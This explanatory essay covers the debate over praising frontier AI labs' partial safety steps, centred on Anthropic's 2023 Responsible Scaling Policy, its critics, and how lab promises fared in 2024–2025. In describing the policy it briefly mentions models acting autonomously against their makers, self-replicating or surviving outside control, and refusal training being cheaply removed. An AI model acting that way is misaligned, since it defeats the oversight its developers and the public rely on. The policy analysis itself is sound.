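# Should AI safety advocates publicly praise frontier labs for partial safety steps?

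## What Anthropic promised in 2023 and the case for praising it

Frontier labs are companies that build the most capable AI models, the best known being Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For more than a decade, a loose community of researchers, policy analysts and donors has warned that such models could cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction. These safety advocates mostly agree that the labs do too little about the danger, but they disagree about how to respond when a lab does something, such as testing its models for dangerous abilities or postponing a training run. Advocates see many of these measures as partial safety steps, which lower the risk without making it safe to keep building. Some publicly credit the company, hoping that it will do more and that its rivals will copy it. Others hold back or object because they think credit makes the race to build more powerful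 AI look responsible and weakens the demand for binding limits.

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in which it promised to match its safeguards to the danger its models posed, and to stop training if the safeguards fell behind. Supporters and opponents of publicly praising labs argue over this policy. Other labs later issued similar documents, and all of them are generally called "safety frameworks."

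### Friends, colleagues and funders

The advocates deciding whether to praise Anthropic often know the people who work there. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, as Nolan reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). Many came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers.

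Some of the ties are older than Anthropic. When the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisors. Both lived in the same house as the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

Money and staff still link Anthropic to the funders of AI safety work. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a major funder of that work, and one of the two billionaires behind it, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, about $112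 billion at the company's November 2026 listing price. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) ties the next wave of grants to such listings, so safety nonprofits have reason to care how they go. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes moving from the funder to the lab after almost seven years.

A defence of Anthropic is not weaker because a friend of the company makes it. But a legislator who hears that "safety experts" welcome a lab's policy would want to know how many of them have worked for the lab, are married to someone who works there, or advised it on that policy.

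### How the first RSP worked

Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophic risks, which it defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. The company was concerned that people might misuse a model, for instance to build a biological weapon, or that a model might act autonomously against its makers' intentions. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens.

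| Level | Abilities of the model | Safeguards for training and storing it | Safeguards for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No meaningful catastrophic risk, as with a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 (Claude 2, in 2023) | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Protection against opportunistic thieves; tests for ASL-3 warning signs | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, misuse detection |
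| ASL-3 | Substantially more risk of catastrophic misuse than search engines and textbooks, or early signs of self-replication | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to beat, and states only at significant expense | Attacks by world-class experts that turn up no risk of catastrophe; monitoring of all use, including by staff |
| ASL-4 | Left undefined, with a promise to define it before training any ASL-3 model | Left undefined | Left undefined |

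The split between the two columns of safeguards matters because a stolen model is dangerous even if its owner never releases it. Anthropic therefore needed the security measures in place to continue training, and the other measures in place before anyone, including its own employees, could use the resulting model.

To find out which level a model had reached, Anthropic promised to test it every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in technique. It set the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided triggering them could grow at most fourfold before the next round, to about two-thirds of the dangerous level, so the next round would catch it in time. This assumes that the tests measure the right abilities, and Anthropic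 conceded that the field was young and its set of tests incomplete. It did close one obvious gap by ruling that a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests could not keep it out of ASL-3, because a thief could train that habit away for less than 1% of the original training cost.

If a model triggered a test and the next level's security was already in place, training could continue. If not, Anthropic would pause training and examine the model. If the test proved over-cautious, the company could resume training after writing a better test and amending the policy. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and built the security for it. If the model had already reached that level, Anthropic would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and consider deleting them.

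This is a conditional pause, a promise to stop if models reach a stated danger level before the matching safeguards are ready. Anthropic called it perhaps the most notable part of the RSP in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prompted by the British government's interest in such policies. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

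Anthropic's board could change the policy, including the promise to pause, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic could also imagine loosening the rules substantially, in consultation with governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was near. In 2026 it removed the promise to pause.

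Much of the design came from outside the company. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was then the evaluations team of Christiano's Alignment Research Center and went by the name ARC Evals. Anthropic thanked it for originating the framework. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) appeared a week after Anthropic's document and set out five things a good policy should contain:

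- limits, meaning the test results that would make further scaling unsafe;
- the protections a developer needs in order to work below those limits;
- procedures for catching early warning signs;
- a commitment to pause if the protections cannot keep up;
- ways for outsiders to check that the developer keeps its word.

METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanked Karnofsky for help with framing. Its template had a broader escape clause than Anthropic's. A developer could keep scaling if it judged its rivals' scaling intolerably dangerous, had exhausted every other remedy, and told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. A month later it edited the post to make clearer that it was not offering RSPs as a substitute for regulation or for a reliable global pause, because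 readers feared people would take them that way.

METR's position was awkward as well as useful. It was an obvious candidate to judge the RSP from outside, but it had advised Anthropic on the policy and helped to write it. Its parent organisation had also helped test a model similar to Claude 2.

### Four things called praise

People who argue about praising labs often mean different things by praise. An advocate can thank a lab for one decision. She can rank it above its rivals, even if she thinks all the labs are reckless. She can endorse the company by advising a graduate to work there or a senator to trust it. Or she can support its policy as a model for law, whatever she thinks of the people who wrote it.

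Advocates can thank a lab, or rank it above its rivals, without endorsing it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, appreciated some of the company's costly decisions but allowed that a lab can be the best of the alternatives and still "insufficient to meet the moment". In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, an online dialogue from October 2023, one speaker suggested welcoming an RSP from any lab, even a wildly unsafe one, because it would give people something concrete to argue with, while withholding full endorsement from Anthropic until it had written its ASL-4 standards. The other speaker doubted that withholding endorsement would count for much as the labs hired more and more of the field.

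Thanking a company for a single act commits the speaker to very little, while endorsing the company covers decisions it has not yet made and is much harder to take back. The main defences in 2023 were mostly of RSPs as a kind of policy and only secondarily of Anthropic, though an audience could easily miss the difference.

### Hubinger: a pause that someone could sign

Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic, helped draft the RSP and disclosed this at the start of his defence of it. He was addressing pause advocates, who want frontier development halted now, usually by law or treaty, until someone has shown it to be safe. Hubinger thought they did good by building public support for regulation, but he complained that they gave labs and governments nothing definite to enact. Anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, so he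 proposed writing that condition into RSPs and campaigning for those.

He described how this might go well. Labs promise to stop development at stated levels of ability. While models are weak, testing what they can do is enough. For models that might be capable of seizing control, every RSP openly leaves the safety test unspecified, because nobody yet knows what evidence would prove such a system safe. Governments see the scheme working and make it compulsory. Meanwhile, researchers learn to understand models' internal workings well enough to specify the test, and any lab that cannot pass it may not resume development.

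Several of Hubinger's reasons were political. Labs and governments will give up hypothetical future gains more readily than present ones, so it is easier to get them to agree to limits that take effect later. Early victories bring advocates influence, which they can use to win larger ones. Once most of an industry has voluntarily accepted a standard, a government can see exactly what to require of the remaining companies. At the time, only Anthropic had published an RSP, and Hubinger thought the survival of the whole idea might depend on public support. On this argument, praise matters because other labs have little reason to bind themselves if the people who asked for limits respond only with scorn to the first lab that does.

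Hubinger presented this as one hopeful story, not a forecast. It depends on governments acting before the dangerous models arrive and on labs keeping expensive promises until then. Critics replied that a company that decides for itself when to end its pause still faces the competitive pressure that made it reluctant to stop.

### Christiano: a help to regulation

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, conceded more to the pause advocates. He agreed that a durable, global and enforced pause, covering computing hardware as well as AI models, would reduce risk more than RSPs could. He also thought a competent state would already be regulating. But he thought the world was unlikely to agree to such a pause without much clearer evidence of danger, and he did not want it to be the only option being considered.

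He supported RSPs largely because he expected them to make laws easier to pass. He thought they would give regulators information about what companies already do and a text to improve on, and would make it respectable to hold that serious precautions may be necessary. He wrote that he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he believed they made regulation harder. Whether they do is a factual question about politics, and he had only modest evidence on it. He said that he was no expert and was relying partly on his impression of what people with more policy experience thought.

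Christiano estimated that a very good RSP could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. When a sceptical reader objected that even a strong international treaty might lower the chance of catastrophe only from about 60% to 50%, he explained that his figure assumed international coordination to regulate AI, so it was not an estimate of what Anthropic's document would achieve by itself.

He liked the concrete test results in Anthropic's RSP that would trigger ASL-3, and put the chance that they would be met before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. He also liked the stated security goal and the requirement to define ASL-4 before going further. But he wanted better tests, outside audits of security, more detail on ASL-4, and independent oversight in place of a board that approved changes to its own rules. He questioned the name too, since a company imposing a 1% risk of extinction is hardly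 "responsible". He was praising a first draft and pressing other labs to do at least as well. A commenter on the essay argued that anyone who faults one lab's RSP should also name the prominent labs that have none and call that worse, because otherwise companies may learn to commit to as little as possible.

Christiano helped design RSPs and also had a formal connection to Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists him among the five initial trustees, whom the board had to consult before changing the RSP. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reports that he stepped down in April 2024 to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

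### Karnofsky: a compromise, and the danger of half a pause

Karnofsky, who was still at Open Philanthropy, also began with a disclosure. He was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

He put the chance of misaligned AI ending up in charge of the world between 10% and 90% if companies built advanced systems soon and on roughly the current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause AI development immediately, including work on hardware and better algorithms. But he disagreed with pause advocates about what their campaign would achieve. It might lead to a pause in only some countries, with researchers moving to the others. It might lead to a ban on large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, so progress would be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. Or it might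 produce badly enforced rules that only cautious developers obeyed, which would let less careful ones take the lead.

He did not think every incomplete pause would backfire. He thought an American law against training runs larger than those of the day would probably be good if it had broad public support, even without international enforcement, but that executive orders the next president would probably cancel would be bad. He was not confident in either opinion, and he thought at least someone should be campaigning for a pause.

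RSPs appealed to Karnofsky because people could support them without sharing his fears. People who find catastrophic risk far-fetched can agree to stop if the tests prove them wrong. So can people who expect safety research to keep up, or who care mostly about America's lead over other countries. Once they all accept that some conditions would justify stopping, advocates can argue for stricter conditions. Karnofsky saw a small risk that governments would treat RSPs as sufficient. He expected legislators to treat the industry's rules as a minimum if there was political support for going further, and he thought a conditional pause was better than nothing if there wasn't. This reasoning leaves out what worries opponents of praise most, which is that approval of the voluntary rules could itself reduce that political support.

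### The race to the top

When Anthropic announced the RSP, it hoped that other labs would widely adopt similar policies and start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to solve safety problems because they must solve them to be allowed to keep scaling. The phrase now also covers competition for staff, customers and reputation.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gave his clearest example of how one company's responsible practice can influence others. He wrote that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. He reported that after a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers or the media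 sometimes have a similar effect.

Public credit affects the first step, in which candidates choose where to work. Candidates can choose Anthropic for practice X only if they have heard of X and believe it matters, and much of what young researchers believe about such practices comes from safety advocates. If advocates refuse to distinguish a lab that does X from one that does not, they weaken the force that Amodei describes. But Amodei is an interested party, and he names neither a practice nor a rival that adopted one. He also admitted that the mechanism works best for the company in the lead, and that a company in the lead speeds up everyone else.

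Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, seized on that admission. If the "top" that Anthropic is racing towards is still badly inadequate, as he believes, then reaching it is not worth setting off a capabilities race. He liked the recruiting story but cautioned that job candidates have to show they fit Anthropic's culture, so they may cite X because it is the thing to say, which gives the rival company a false idea of how much X matters to recruits. Mowshowitz thought the effects were usually good anyway. A useful practice still helps when a rival adopts it because of a mistaken belief. It would be a problem if the practice sounded responsible and was easy to copy but did little to reduce risk, because candidates can recite it just as easily as one that does.

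## The objections to praise in 2023 and the replies

In 2023, several critics thought the RSP itself was a practice of this kind, one that sounded responsible and was easy to copy. Most of them wrote in late October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit, where supporters were promoting RSPs to governments.

### A safety policy with no stated limit on risk

Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, especially nuclear power. Those industries require anyone who runs a dangerous activity to state how much risk is acceptable and then show that the real risk is lower. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, posted as simeon_c (2023), he argued that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) did neither. He thought officials would struggle to notice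 this, because the difference between a strict RSP and a weak one lay in details that nobody had put numbers on. He therefore expected RSPs to do harm unless their supporters changed both the policies and how they described them.

Anthropic's RSP called an ASL-3 model "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the outside world, and Campos asked whether that meant 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He doubted that Anthropic's staff could show the chance was below 1 in 1,000. American regulators, by comparison, require a reactor design to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Campos raised the same objection to METR's example of a dangerous ability, which was a model that would let most people with a life sciences degree develop a bioweapon about as well as specialists with PhDs. He asked why the threshold was "most" and whether 10% would be acceptable. Nobody could answer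 that without a stated limit, such as a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity.

Campos also objected that the labs tested for dangers they had already thought of and had no systematic way to look for others. He compared this to Chernobyl, where the engineers had not believed their accident was possible. He further argued that any lab could use METR's escape clause for developers with more dangerous rivals, because no lab thinks of itself as the reckless one, though he acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version of the clause.

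Campos also objected to the name. He had asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction in a given year, and several answers were above 1%, the highest being 5%. An informal survey like this is weak evidence for any particular number, and Campos wanted an independent panel to estimate the risk properly. But he thought "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate name if the true figure was anywhere near 1%. He suggested calling the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and adding a warning that governments should not adopt them as policy.

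Campos also objected to how defenders argued. They praised an idealised RSP, he wrote, while labs adopted weak ones, and they dismissed criticism of weak commitments by saying that this was only the first version. Christiano's tenfold reduction in risk, which was never an estimate for Anthropic's own document, shows how easily this happens. Campos asked for an example of any industry that had tightened its standards so much within five years. Aviation had taken decades and many crashes to do it. Karnofsky replied that a single company can revise its policy much faster than an industry can revise a standard. That is true, but a company can loosen its policy just as fast, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

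One supporter of RSPs found the critique frustrating because he agreed that the existing policies were insufficient. For him the question was whether putting RSPs into law would make stricter laws easier to pass later, and he thought it would, because AI's growing economic importance would keep giving governments new occasions to legislate. Campos had addressed this in a single paragraph, saying he expected that dangerous systems would arrive too soon for governments to fix a weak law and that labs would lobby for the weak version.

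Another difficulty for Campos was that any probability assigned to a poorly understood AI model would be largely opinion. He replied that nuclear engineers were in much the same position in the 1970s and learned to estimate risks by practising. He also admitted that experts from other industries considered the general risk management standard he recommended very weak.

### Who has to prove what

Under an RSP, a lab may keep scaling until a test finds danger. Many critics thought a lab should instead have to show that its next model is safe before building it. They argued that the tests were new and nobody understood the models well, so a test that found no danger was poor evidence of safety. They added that a mistake might be irreversible, and that most of the people who would suffer from it had never agreed to the risk.

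Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause, wanted developers to have to convince an outside body that their models were safe. He also objected to presuming that a pause would end, since making the next generation of models safe might prove impossible. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who was organising protests for a pause, also wanted the burden of proof to fall on developers. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, a 2023 conversation hosted by the forum user jacobjacob, she called for an end to the "bizarre situation" in which critics had to prove that AI was dangerous.

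Part of the dispute was about whether careful testing could reliably establish what a model was able to do, as Hubinger had written. A critic objected that people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, and that a model connected to other software can do things it cannot do alone. Hubinger conceded that he had probably put it too strongly, but he thought such techniques added little compared with scaling. He gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and said it did not help much on most tasks. Within a year OpenAI had released models trained to reason in this way, with large gains in mathematics and programming. Retesting every three months, as Anthropic had promised to do, would have caught some improvements of this kind, though possibly after customers were already using them.

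Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, gave a more general reply to Elmore in the dialogue. Society usually lets companies release a product, people complain about its faults, and the companies or the government fix them. Miles thought this was good enough for most AI, and that demanding proof of safety first would slow everything down and leave many problems unsolved for longer. He made an exception for AI that could outdo humans in general and pursue goals of its own. Even for that kind of AI, he pointed out, no technology is free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk the benefits justify, which is the limit Campos had found missing.

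The two sides were closer than they seemed on whether developers should bear the burden of proof. Karnofsky's ideal pause would put it on them, since the pause would end only when it was clear how to go further with negligible risk of catastrophe. He supported RSPs because he did not expect to get such a pause. A reader of his essay thought governments might have accepted a stricter rule if the safety community had united behind one, and that such rules became less realistic each time a respected group called them unrealistic.

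### What the public hears

Elmore, who went on to found PauseAI US, objected to praise mainly because of its effect on the public. She argued that most people cannot judge an AI model's dangers themselves, so they watch what experts do. They assume that anyone who believed a company might kill everyone would be protesting in the street. If they see those experts advising the company, working for it and welcoming its policies, they conclude that the danger is small or that someone is dealing with it, and they stop asking for a law. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, from early 2024, she asked listeners to imagine climate activists and oil executives dating and going to the same parties. She thought the labs had "captured" the people who cared about safety and persuaded them that the way to do safety was to build a model and then test it.

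Even so, in 2023 she did not oppose all praise. She had come from animal advocacy, where the Good Food Institute celebrated an investment by the meat producer Tyson Foods in a start-up growing meat without animals, while the Humane League ran campaigns against Tyson. She argued that companies make voluntary concessions when the alternative is worse for them, and that radicals make moderates look reasonable. On this theory, a lab could adopt a partial safety step because protesters had embarrassed it, even if nobody praised it. The theory also allows some advocates to praise the lab, provided that others keep up the pressure.

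Her later comments leave less room for praise. "It should hurt to work with AI companies," she wrote in June 2025 in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread she began in 2022. In another comment, Elmore held the average effective altruist complicit in "safetywashing" OpenAI and Anthropic, which means helping them look responsible without a matching reduction in risk. In November 2025, Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic in a long post where he admitted that its technology might destroy humanity's future. Elmore replied with one word, "Sellout". Foom magazine opened its interview with her, *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, with this exchange. The interviewer had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith, but her reply made him wonder whether he had been too forgiving. In Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Elmore also accused Mowshowitz of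 selling out, and even Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of shutting frontier AI down.

*Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* (2026) makes a similar argument by comparing AI with gene editing. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of human embryos, leading figures condemned him and governments reacted quickly. AI labs have met with more leniency, which the essay argues is why comparable norms for training AI are lacking.

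Elmore's critics mostly doubted her tactics. Miles came to agree that a pause would be better than no pause, but was not convinced that campaigning for one would make the world better, because political actions often have the opposite of their intended effect. Chris Leong, replying to her 2025 remarks, thought shouting at people works when they have a clear and realistic path to take, and otherwise causes strife for very little gain. Another reader guessed that most effective altruists opposed an early pause on its merits, and that what she saw as cowardice was often disagreement. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, supported her. He had struggled with courage while working there, and he thought money, status and peer pressure affect even people who believe they are immune.

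Elmore's own polling evidence fits her theory badly. In August 2023, 76% of American adults worried that AI could cause human extinction, and 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. By then, safety researchers had worked at the labs for years without reassuring the public. Her argument may apply better to legislators and their staff, who hear from experts more often than voters do.

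### The accusation of lying

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, co-founders of the AI company Conjecture, said that they had met the problem in just such conversations. On 24 October Leahy and Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, accused much of the safety community of misleading the public about its beliefs. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Many people in the community believe that a saner world would already have stopped work on human-level AI, and that carrying on has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone.
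2. They say so quietly or not at all, while loudly supporting milder policies, in order to keep their influence.
3. Politicians and journalists therefore conclude that most experts think there is an acceptable way to continue.
4. Hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive.

Leahy and Alfour's "newest example" was RSPs. They reported that people had repeatedly told them they were a minority even among those worried about AI, and that companies used the RSP against them. They wrote that Amodei had used it to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position, and that METR had called its own proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour were hardly neutral, but theirs was some of the only first-hand testimony in 2023 about how praise affected a campaign for stronger measures.

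Readers attacked nearly every step of the argument. One wrote that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15, so long as she doesn't conceal that she wants $20. Ryan Greenblatt, who was friendly with many of the people accused, disputed the first premise. He thought that good RSPs, enforced by a regulator, could bring the risk below 5%, and that many of the accused also saw ways to get it below 10% without a pause. If so, they were not hiding a belief that a pause was the only way to do that. He added that it is hard to say which pause would help, since one that stopped large training runs but not chip production might achieve little.

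The article criticized Christiano most harshly, calling his silence the loudest. He answered that he had never hidden his views, and pointed to *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, which he had written the week before because several people had asked him where he stood. Karnofsky gave the same reason for writing *We're Not Ready* (2023). Once both essays were out, the accusation had little force against either man, but the essays helped the people pressing for candour, because a pause advocate could now tell a legislator that two of the RSP's leading supporters thought a well-enforced global pause would be safer.

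The charge fits some company leaders better. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about his old remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Altman answered by talking about jobs. When Gary Marcus, a scientist who was also testifying, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was, Altman spoke only of "significant harm to the world".

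Meanwhile a group called Control AI, run by a colleague of Leahy and Alfour, was driving a truck around London's Parliament Square. One side played a video of Christiano giving his estimates of the chance of catastrophe, and the back read "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano, considered it an attack on him. Others thought it only quoted an expert accurately. Another commenter found it suspicious that people worried about extinction had decided they could contribute most by fighting others who shared the worry. A third argued that the safety-minded labs had made the campaigners' job much easier, because people take a warning more seriously when the heads of the leading AI companies repeat it. The campaigners' defenders replied that without those labs the technology might have arrived later, and that eminent scientists would have warned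 the public anyway.

### When an improvement is mistaken for a solution

Karnofsky's main answer to all these objections was that opposing an improvement merely because people might think it is enough "feels icky to me in a way that's hard to articulate".

Some of his readers thought he had assumed the point in dispute. One replied that an RSP may not be an improvement at all if people mistake it for a solution. She argued that if the tests miss the behaviour that matters, a lab has every incentive to pass them and announce that its model is safe, which leaves the public with less accurate information than before. She also objected to calling RSPs a compromise, because a person whose life is under threat does not negotiate over how many limbs to lose. Another reader worried that the British government, which was looking for something to show its voters, might settle for a weak measure from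 the companies at a time when it would have accepted a stronger one.

These answers work only if the confusion is common and very harmful. A lab that secures its models against theft has reduced a real danger, however newspapers interpret it.

### Soares ranks the policies and fails them all

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to give credit without adding to the confusion. Before the summit, the British government had asked seven companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. Soares, who wanted an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI, reviewed six of the replies. He thought none was close to adequate but some were importantly better than others. He ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, with DeepMind and Microsoft well behind them, then Amazon, and Meta last.

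He gave Anthropic more credit than OpenAI, mainly because Anthropic's RSP showed that the company took the possibility of ASL-4 models more seriously. He thought it was good for companies to name conditions under which they would pause, as a first step towards not approaching the precipice at all. But he also said that no scaling of frontier AI was responsible at the time, and he would have preferred companies to promise not to scale unless they really needed to. He considered asking them for policies much less important than limiting computing power, monitoring chips and having independent actuaries estimate the risk each lab imposed.

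Soares's ranking of the companies was less solid than his verdict that they all failed. He first placed Microsoft above DeepMind, then changed his mind when his colleague Matthew Gray pointed out that DeepMind had mentioned bioweapons while Microsoft had not mentioned catastrophes. Gray rated OpenAI and Anthropic about equal, and warned that written policies offer little to judge unless a company says something foolish. A company can also quote its first place in such a ranking and leave out that every company failed. Still, a legislator who read Soares's own summary could not have concluded that the risks were under control.

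### A break-even example

The disagreement between the two camps is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose public praise for one lab's policy makes its rivals 10 percentage points more likely to copy it, and copying it would cut the chance of catastrophe by 1 point. Suppose the praise also makes a binding law 2 points less likely to pass, and the law would cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 points.

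| Outcome | Change in its likelihood | Cut in risk if it happens | Expected effect of praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals copy the policy | 10 points higher | 1 point | Risk falls by 0.1 points |
| A binding law passes | 2 points lower | 10 points | Risk rises by 0.2 points |

Here, praise raises the risk by a net 0.1 points. If it lowered the law's chances by only 0.5 points, the loss would be 0.05 points and praise would do net good. The two effects cancel out when praise makes the law 1 point less likely.

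Campos would dispute the 1-point benefit of copying, since he thought nobody had shown how much risk an RSP removes. Elmore would say that rivals might adopt the policy under pressure, without any praise, and that praise could reduce the chance of a law by much more than 2 points. Leahy and Alfour would agree with her about the law. Karnofsky would question the 10-point benefit of a law, because a badly designed or badly enforced one might achieve little or even backfire. Hubinger and Christiano would deny that praise makes a law less likely. They expected voluntary policies to make one more likely, in which case praise helps in both rows. Nobody in 2023 had measured the effect of praise on a law's prospects, and no opinion poll is precise enough to distinguish a fall of 2 points from a fall of half a point.

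## How praised promises fared in 2024 and 2025

Supporters of praise had predicted that other labs would copy Anthropic's policy and that voluntary policies would make laws easier to pass. Later events at least partly tested both predictions. By the end of 2025, a dozen companies had safety frameworks and California had a law requiring them. But during 2024 and 2025, labs also reinterpreted, rewrote or failed to keep several of the promises that advocates had praised.

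### How safety frameworks spread

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. The companies also promised to say what level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. Much of the industry had now adopted a version of Anthropic's conditional pause, at least on paper.

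*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve of the companies had kept the promise to publish. Six had not, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China.

Laws followed these promises. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

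It is hard to say how much of this advocates achieved by praising Anthropic. Nine of the twelve companies published only after governments had asked them to and set a date. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published earlier, but they too had first described their policies in October 2023, when the British government requested them. Governments got the idea for these policies from advocates. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* recounts that METR introduced the idea in 2023 and Anthropic was the first to try it. So the people who designed and promoted the template have a good claim to some of the credit. Those who praised Anthropic for adopting it have a weaker claim, since no lab is known to have written a framework because a rival was being praised.

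The copies were also weak. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to leave important decisions for later, even decisions about pausing. In July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded specific danger thresholds in the company's draft framework. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version in August. In the invented example above, this would mean that rivals were quite likely to copy the policy, but each copy probably didn't reduce the risk by much.

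### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI said it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured to date on the problem.

Advocates credited the pledge immediately. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), called it "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower", though he remained deeply sceptical of the research plan. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, overstated the pledge when it described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". OpenAI had pledged 20% of the computing power it had in July 2023, to be used over four years, and its total was growing quickly. If that total started at 100 units and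 doubled every year, it would reach 1,600 by July 2027, and the promised 20 units would be 1.25% of it.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. In a statement quoted by The Blaze, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team's work said it never received what OpenAI had promised, Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, according to Quartz. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left by August. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share of computing power at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually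 spent*.

Growth in OpenAI's total cannot explain a share that small so early. If the total doubled every year, the promised 20 units would still have been 10% of it after a year. OpenAI told American senators that it had always meant the computing power for safety work across the company and was still honouring the commitment. The original announcement did say that many teams would contribute. It also set no schedule, so OpenAI could have saved most of the computing power for the last of the four years without breaking its promise.

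AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies on safety, had launched a few weeks before the resignations. A reader complained that it gave OpenAI no credit for the pledge. He had heard OpenAI employees grumble that the superalignment team had too much computing power, which he took as a sign that the pledge was more than safety-washing. The site's author answered that the smallest amount of computing power consistent with the pledge's wording was "quite little". The wording turned out to be a better guide than the employees' complaints.

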